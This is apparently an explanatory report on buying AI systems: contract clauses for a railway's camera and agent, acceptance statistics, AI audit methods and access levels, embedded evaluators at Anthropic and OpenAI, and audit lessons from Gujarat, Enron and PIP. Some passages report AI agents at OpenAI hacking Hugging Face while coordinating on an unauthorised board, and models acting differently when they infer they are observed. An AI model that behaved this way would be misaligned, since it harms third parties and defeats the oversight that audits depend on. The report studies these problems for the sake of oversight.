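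Most disputes won't involve a lie, so buyers need milder remedies too. Holding back part of the price until the system passes an acceptance test gives the vendor a reason to fix faults while its engineers are still on the project. A right to suspend use protects passengers while the parties argue. Termination is the heaviest remedy, but the railway can't credibly threaten it without another way to run its trains. OMB therefore requires agencies to seek terms against "vendor lock-in", such as rights to take their data elsewhere and training for whoever takes over. If the government terminates for cause, GSA's clause caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order's value.

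An acceptance test must also be fair to the vendor. Suppose the contract permits a true miss rate of 0.3% and the examiner stages 3,000 obstacles, with δ = 0.01. The camera passes if it misses at most two. A camera with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a third of the permitted rate, would still fail 58% of the time, because it would miss three obstacles on average. A sensible vendor would refuse those terms or raise its price. With five attempts on fresh cases, the same camera would pass at least once 94% of the time. In a single test of 10,000 obstacles, the limit would be 17 misses, and the camera would pass almost 99% of the time. A buyer who can't afford the larger test should therefore allow several attempts, each using the stricter δ.

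### Why use contracts, and where they fail

Procurement requirements can take effect quickly. GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and had a clause in force seven and a half months later, without a vote in Congress, while the European standards for Article 15 missed their deadline. Government purchases can also change products for other customers, since a vendor that builds a testing interface for federal agencies has already paid for most of what a railway would need.

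Officials can write and withdraw procurement requirements quickly. OMB's acquisition memo replaced one from the previous administration, its neutrality memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and GSA can rescind its clause. A vendor would therefore have reason to wait before spending several years building better evidence.

The buyer also has to know what to ask for. OMB wants agencies to assemble a team with expertise in areas such as security, privacy, law and evaluation, which a small railway or a town council may not be able to do. Zava, a writer on technology management, points out that time to evaluate a new model is useless to a buyer who has no tests to run. Buyers may be tempted to have AI evaluate bids. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies do this.

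Vendors can refuse a buyer's terms, even when the buyer is the US government. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, links the first draft of GSA's clause to the government's public break with Anthropic, which followed a dispute over limits the company placed on the use of its models. Under the final clause, the government's terms override a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the June draft. But vendors also won concessions in the final version, which relaxed the neutrality terms to "reasonable efforts" and exempted fully open models from some of the rules on foreign control. The railway has far less to offer vendors, so it will usually get their standard terms.

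Small vendors have the opposite problem, because compliance costs take a larger share of their revenue. The Pentagon estimated that an outside CMMC assessment, with the yearly affirmations, would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one $118,000. That is 3.5% of revenue for a company with $1 million a year in defence sales and about 0.004% for one with $1 billion, not counting the cost of meeting the requirements. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its AI clause and to reduce compliance burdens that would fall unevenly (PSC, 2026). GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates government-wide deals with technology companies, signed its first direct contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Discounts and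 scale may explain that better than compliance costs do. But if only the largest vendors can afford the assessments, the railway may be unable to buy from the small specialist that makes the best camera.

Governments can also use their purchasing power for ends that have little to do with whether a product works. The neutrality memo is partly an example. A model that admits uncertainty and gets its facts right is a better product, but "ideological neutrality" is a political standard, and officials who dislike a vendor could apply it selectively. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that a presidential order in November 2026 made the White House a gatekeeper for contractors' dealings with Congress and let agencies suspend or bar companies that didn't comply. The order has no connection with AI, but it shows how easily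 a government can attach a new condition to contracts that companies depend on, and a safety condition would rest on the same power. Officials would find it harder to punish a company for its politics if the contract used narrow, measurable terms, such as a miss rate on hidden test cases.

### Clauses for the railway

The railway could start from GSA's clause and the EU's model clauses, and add the thresholds that both leave out. In plain words, its contracts might include these terms:

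1. Performance. "The camera will miss no more than 3 obstacles in 1,000 under the conditions in Schedule A. An examiner whom the railway chooses will test this on cases the vendor has not seen. The vendor may make five attempts, and the railway will see the result of each."
2. Attacks. "Before the agent goes live, testers who know how its defences work will try to hijack it. They will report the number of attempts and successes for each scenario. The railway may refuse the agent if any scenario in Schedule B succeeds more often than the rate stated there."
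3. Powers. "The agent may take only the actions in Schedule C. The vendor will not add an action or raise a limit without the railway's written consent."
4. Changes. "The vendor will not change the camera's software without the railway's approval. It will give 60 days' notice before it replaces the agent's language model, and both versions will be available for at least 30 of those days. The railway may keep the old version until the new one passes the same tests."
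5. Audit. "Once a year, and after any serious incident, an auditor independent of both parties may examine the vendor's test records, security and training data. The auditor will send the report to both parties at the same time. The vendor may ask the auditor to remove trade secrets but not findings."
6. Incidents. "The vendor will tell the railway within 72 hours if it learns of a successful attack, a theft of the model or a fault that could affect safety, including at another customer."
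7. Records. "The vendor will keep each report the agent reads, each action it takes and the model version that took it, for three years, and the railway may download them at any time."
8. Payment. "The railway will hold back 20% of the price until the system passes the tests in clauses 1 and 2. It pays nothing for any period in which it has suspended the system because of a fault."
9. Ending. "The railway may suspend the system at any time. If the vendor has not corrected a serious fault within 60 days, the railway may end the contract, and the vendor will return its data and help a successor take over for six months."
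10. Honesty. "The vendor's statements about testing and security are conditions of payment. If it knew that one was false, or did not care whether it was true, it will repay the fees it received while the statement stood."
11. Suppliers. "The vendor will obtain the same promises from any company whose model it uses, or list in Schedule D the ones it could not obtain."
12. Precedence. "These terms override anything in the vendor's online terms of service."

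The numbers are negotiable. The 60 days in clause 4 are realistic, since Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026. A vendor can realistically keep the old version after the retirement date only if it runs the model on its own machines. A vendor that rents its model from a large developer would have to list this requirement and most of clause 5 in Schedule D. GSA faced the same limit, so its clause requires little when another company retires the model.

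Schedule D might be the most useful page of the contract, because it would show the railway which risks it has to manage itself. If the developer won't give notice of small changes, the railway could look for them by running 300 old reports through the agent every night, using different ones each time, and comparing the agent's orders with those the railway's engineers approved. If the agent normally gets 1% wrong and the railway investigates whenever it finds eight or more errors in a night, it would have about four false alarms a year. If an unannounced update raised the error rate to 3%, the railway would have about a 68% chance of noticing on the first night and about a 90% chance by the second.

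## What does an auditor examine, and how much access is needed?

Clause 5 of the railway's contract lets an independent auditor examine the vendor's test records, security and training data once a year. The work would run in roughly this order:

1. Agree with both parties on the claims to check and the criteria for judging them.
2. Examine the company, including how it protects its models and handles incidents.
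3. Test the model, and the whole system as customers use it.
4. Check that the safeguards the company has documented operate in practice.
5. Write an opinion that states how far readers can rely on it.
6. Return to see whether the company has fixed the faults.

### Agreeing on the claims

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as a statement that a named system or component will keep behaving acceptably under stated conditions, with a rule for deciding what is acceptable. The auditor decides whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim. A test of a camera in fog, for example, would be one piece of that evidence, alongside records and monitoring data.

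The team searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and used them to derive 43 requirements for any method of robustness auditing. They asked 128 practitioners to rate these, then added a 44th, about components from other companies, because two respondents pointed out that it was missing. The table applies the main requirements to the railway.

| The audit must specify | For the railway |
|---|---|
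| The claim and the rule for accepting it | The camera misses at most 3 obstacles in 1,000 |
| The boundary of the system | Lens, classifier and the connection to the brakes |
| Disturbances, attacks and exclusions | Rain, low sun and two attack programs; snow excluded, with the reason |
| The test data | Where the images came from, who labelled them and what they leave out |
| The auditor's access | Queries only, or also weights, code, logs and staff |
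| Components from other companies | The agent's language model, which the auditor may be unable to inspect |
| Trade-offs | How many extra false alarms the vendor accepted to miss fewer obstacles |
| The role of people | Who can override the agent, and what they see when they do |
| Triggers for a new assessment | A new lens, a new model or a new kind of attack |
| The contents of the report | Evidence, findings, limitations and remaining risks |

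About 81% of the ratings were favourable. This is weak support, because only about 8% of those invited responded and few people in the field would object to stating an audit's scope. Nobody has yet checked whether audits that follow the list find more faults. It is still useful as a checklist, because if the result is bad, the vendor can dispute anything the parties left open.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, has a wider scope. It covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, so it would apply to the developer of the agent's language model but not to the camera's vendor. The auditor looks for misuse by customers, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. The team checked these categories against 300 recent entries in a public database of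 AI incidents and found that they covered every entry involving both frontier AI and serious harm.

For each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, because a vendor could otherwise pick measures it already does well on. They also think an audit of a company that builds on another developer's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. The agent's vendor is such a company, so its auditor would have to say how much of the audit opinion depends on a model that nobody outside its developer has examined.

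### Examining the company

An auditor can misjudge the risk even if all its findings about what it examined are correct. The auditor might test version 4.2 of the classifier while half the trains run an older version. The vendor might relax one of the agent's filters a week after the test. A model that summarises reports well might feed software that closes lines without a second check. The camera might resist every attack while any of the vendor's engineers could copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors and argue that the auditor should examine the whole company.

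The auditor would ask where every copy of the weights is kept, who can read it, and whether anyone could export it without triggering an alarm. At least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. The auditor would also check staff access by comparing the list of accounts with the list of current employees, looking for people who left months ago. The auditor would examine suppliers too, including the company that hosts the vendor's computers and the firm that labelled the training images, which had an opportunity to plant a backdoor. To assess incident handling, the auditor could trace a past incident from the first report to the repair.

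At a large developer, the auditor would also want records of how the company used its computing power. A gap might mean the company has trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or merely that it keeps poor records.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none.

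Kim and colleagues have written interview questions for this purpose, a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, a rubric for scoring the process and its results, and a template for the report. They applied these to software that tags business documents at a large private company and to a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experienced practitioners about the framework.

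The two trials revealed problems specific to each system and suggested that an assessment needs flexible procedures and good timing. However, the researchers ran the trials themselves, so it's unclear how well the materials would work for others. The framework is also based on the assumption that a better process leads to a better system. That seems likely, but Kim and colleagues accept that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

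The vendor may object that the auditor would learn its trade secrets. The audit is also a security risk, because an auditor who holds a copy of the weights and a list of unrepaired faults is an attractive target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors read the most sensitive material on the vendor's premises or on devices the vendor monitors, and that the contract make the auditors liable for leaks. Different auditors can examine different parts, so that nobody outside the vendor sees everything.

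Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a vendor that sees the tests can train its system to pass them. A secure computing environment can in principle hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the vendor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

If the vendor refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says this can make the auditor's findings less credible. Some Google DeepMind staff thought the website AI Lab Watch's ratings were less credible after it gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little. But if the auditor makes a best guess instead, vendors benefit from hiding bad news. For the railway, it would probably be best for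 the auditor to report the refusal and list the conclusions it could not reach as a result.

### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes. Owotogbe and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to everything around the model, such as code, documents, training data and the company's own test results.

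Black-box tests can find basic safeguard failures and dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out. But they can also make a model look much more robust than it is, because an attack that uses the model's weights may work much better, as in the PROSAC experiment.

White-box access also lets an auditor retrain a model to find out what it could do if somebody removed its safeguards. For a hosted model, the vendor could instead give the auditor access to a version without safeguards.

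Documents that explain how a defence works also help auditors. Nasr and colleagues found that testers who know this can attack the defence more effectively.

Documents can also reveal faults in the company's reasoning, which no test of the model would find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

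Such reviews depend on material the public doesn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on an earlier review. For that earlier review, Anthropic had supplied five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Even full access to a model just before its release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of some models since GPT-4, which gives testers more time but doesn't show them how the company monitors its own agents.

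Models that recognise tests are a problem for auditors at every level of access. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026 that leading models behaved differently depending on who they inferred the user was. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. An auditor working from the developer's office might also get more cautious answers. Older models' written reasoning sometimes included a remark that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning does not, so auditors can no longer detect the problem by reading it.

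Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behavior when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples can't reveal problems before they happen. The railway could address both points by inserting invented attacks into the agent's ordinary stream of reports, as long as somebody intercepted the resulting orders before a crew set off. The invented reports would have to look like real ones, including the usual spelling mistakes.

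### Checking that the safeguards operate

Suppose the vendor requires two managers to approve every request to read the weights. The auditor could draw 60 requests at random from the past year and check each for both approvals. If all 60 have them, the formula for held-out bounds gives an upper limit of about 5% on the true violation rate, with δ = 0.05. If the auditor checked only 25 requests and found no violations, the limit would be about 11%.

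An auditor who samples only from the list of access requests will miss an engineer who copied the weights without asking, however large the sample. The auditor should therefore also start from the computer's log of who opened the files and look for an approval matching each entry. This check proves little if the vendor could have edited the log.

The auditor can take the same approach to the vendor's tests, rerunning some to see whether the vendor reported the results honestly and checking whether anyone released a version that had failed. The auditor must also confirm that customers are using the version being audited. A checksum confirms this for the camera. For a language model on someone else's servers, the auditor may have to compare statistical patterns in its answers.

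Vendors often offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of this kind of audit. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company chooses the controls it uses to meet the criteria, so the accountants may never test whether the AI system can be fooled.

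ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that a company has policies, responsibilities and a procedure for assessing risks, and that an outside body approved them. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate, and Kim and colleagues describe it as guidance that organisations mainly use internally.

Both documents can save the auditor time. A recent Type 2 report with few exceptions might replace much of the work on staff accounts, if it covers the computers that store the weights. The vendor may have had only its payroll system examined, so the auditor should read the report's system description before its opinion.

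### Writing the opinion

Two auditors can both report "no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Work and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could remain hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, a few documents and interviews | Testing one system by standard methods found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
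| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret models; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access, continuous monitoring | The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring; hardware that somebody tampered with | Several million dollars a year |
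| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections, logs that reveal tampering | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels describe confidence in the auditor's findings, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but hoped that heavy investment might change that in 2027. They intend level 4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

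The columns on what each level can find and miss are the authors' judgement. Nobody has planted faults in several companies and counted how many auditors found at each level. Financial auditing and arms control, which the authors draw on, give some reason to believe the ordering of the levels, but a buyer shouldn't treat "moderate assurance" as a probability.

The camera's vendor has one small product and one set of weights, so a level 2-style audit would probably cost much less there than at a frontier developer. The railway should ask for at least a level 2-style audit, because at level 1 the auditor largely takes the vendor's word about its own practices.

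The audit report should state the scope, the level, the reasons for each conclusion and the assumptions behind it. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication. They would give the company's board the full text, while the public may get a shorter version. Readers of the short version have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't see. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism, because the auditor turns private facts into a conclusion others may read.

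### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic can remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

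METR's first results after this announcement appeared on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

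Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to any rival. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read that evidence differently, but the redactions prevent them from examining it.

Redactions had mattered less in earlier reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In a separate review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether it agreed with the reasons given for them.

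Private access changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

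OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It involves METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as apparently much more restrictive than the promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, during which its team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

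| Evaluator and host | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like, with internal tools | Anthropic may redact sensitive material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI may redact confidential material; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
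| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's own account of the rule about what staff say. The rule is a severe limit if auditors mainly need access to people, as Chiodo argues, because an engineer who admits to a problem in conversation may be the only source for it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and choose its own priorities within that run.

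Transluce will publish what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. But Transluce can't publish anything about the internal models, which Apollo considers a source of some of the most severe risks.

Evaluators learn more when they work closely with staff, but they may also find it harder to criticise. In Krywko's article, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement that Amodei proposed "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The next section covers how to keep auditors independent.

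The railway's clause 5 lets the vendor ask the auditor to remove trade secrets but not findings. Anthropic's redactions were consistent with such a rule and still removed most of the key evidence. The railway should therefore add a provision letting one expert of its own read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

An auditor may also have to investigate after something has gone wrong. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Apollo Research argues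 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

The inquiry used about $400,000 of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to a news report on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies provide it with access and tokens.

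The company under investigation therefore supplied the investigators' main tool. The model they used also belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. A related model might miss the same warning signs or judge the other model's reasoning too leniently. There is no evidence that this happened, and few other models could have done the work. A future inquiry could reduce this risk by giving the same records to another company's model, if confidentiality rules allow, or by having people read a random sample. If they read 300 randomly chosen records that the model had cleared and found no misconduct, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the cleared records contain any. In a coordinated attack, though, the few records that matter could easily fall within that 1%.

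### After the report

The auditor should return to check the fixes with new cases. The company may also change its claims. After criticising the staff survey, METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

Findings about a model go out of date quickly. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, nearly four months earlier. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and its settings, and withdrawing the finding automatically when one of them changes materially. They admit that there is no agreed threshold for a material change.

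They also suggest checking each part as often as it changes. The auditor might review the vendor's management and security once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident when it happens, and leave the system's daily behaviour to automatic monitoring.

This would suit the railway's camera, whose software changes only with the railway's approval. The agent is harder to audit, because the contract lets the vendor replace its language model on 60 days' notice and a level 2 audit takes months. The auditor could finish a report on a model the agent no longer uses. The railway should ask for separate opinions on the company and on the model, so that a new model invalidates only one of them, and repeat the attack tests before the vendor withdraws the old version.

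## Do independent audits tell the truth, and who should pay for them?

The railway can specify exactly what an auditor must examine and still receive a misleading report. In most industries, the company under examination chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds serious faults may lose that client, and one with a reputation for leniency will attract others. Even without taking a bribe, an auditor can favor the vendor by accepting a narrow scope, testing fewer cases, or giving it the benefit of the doubt.

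Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays for an assessment affects its result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. But the two agencies may have differed in other ways too, a problem Duflo and her colleagues addressed by running an experiment.

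### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

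The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically within two weeks.
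4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. The table compares these with the auditors' readings. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

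| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with repeat measurements (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

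Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This is the most important result for AI, because many proposals focus on who is qualified to audit and don't address auditors' incentives.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern probably arose because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened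 to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including that those plants had records of earlier violations.

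The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the checks if plants can still choose their auditors. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

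The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. A company can therefore pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the price.

A second examiner can repeat some of the measurements in an AI audit, such as the track camera's miss rate, just as they could repeat a pollution reading. A conclusion such as "the vendor manages incidents well" is much harder to check, because two honest auditors might disagree. The Gujarat method should therefore work best for the measurable parts of an audit.

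### Company accounts

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Under the act, a listed company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, appoints the auditor. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years.

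The Act also created a supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors re-examine a sample of each large firm's audits every year and count those in which the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. The table gives these deficiency rates for the six largest US firms, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

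| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how often an ordinary audit is deficient. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Even so, a quarter of the inspected audits by the four leading firms lacked sufficient evidence in 2023, although auditing has had detailed standards, licensed practitioners and a dedicated supervisor for two decades. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For audits of brokerages it was still 66% in 2025,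 according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

It is unclear how much of the latest improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been 14–17%, instead of 8%, if the earlier trend had continued. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had meanwhile replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or the Commission may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, though it calls this speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

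Enforcement has weakened. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-quality cases completed in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five afterwards. The improvement at BDO and Grant Thornton could reflect either better audits or more lenient inspections. A later fall in the number of companies that have to correct their published accounts would be better evidence that audits had improved, since it doesn't depend on the inspectors' judgement.

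### European notified bodies

Under European product law, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that assesses its product. The best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. About 300,000 women received PIP implants.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's design documents and quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland didn't have the implants tested or inspect the company's purchase records, which could have revealed how little medical gel it was buying. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

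TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was a victim of the fraud and did what the law required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice largely agreed on the law, holding that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts nevertheless held the company liable for negligence.

The criteria in this case were reasonably clear, since the approved documents specified the gel, but nobody compared the documents with the product. EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples. The railway could likewise check the camera's checksum on a train it chooses without notice.

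One scandal doesn't show how often notified bodies fail. No one publishes a series of inspection results comparable to the PCAOB's, so a buyer can't easily tell a careful notified body from a lax one.

### New York's hiring audits

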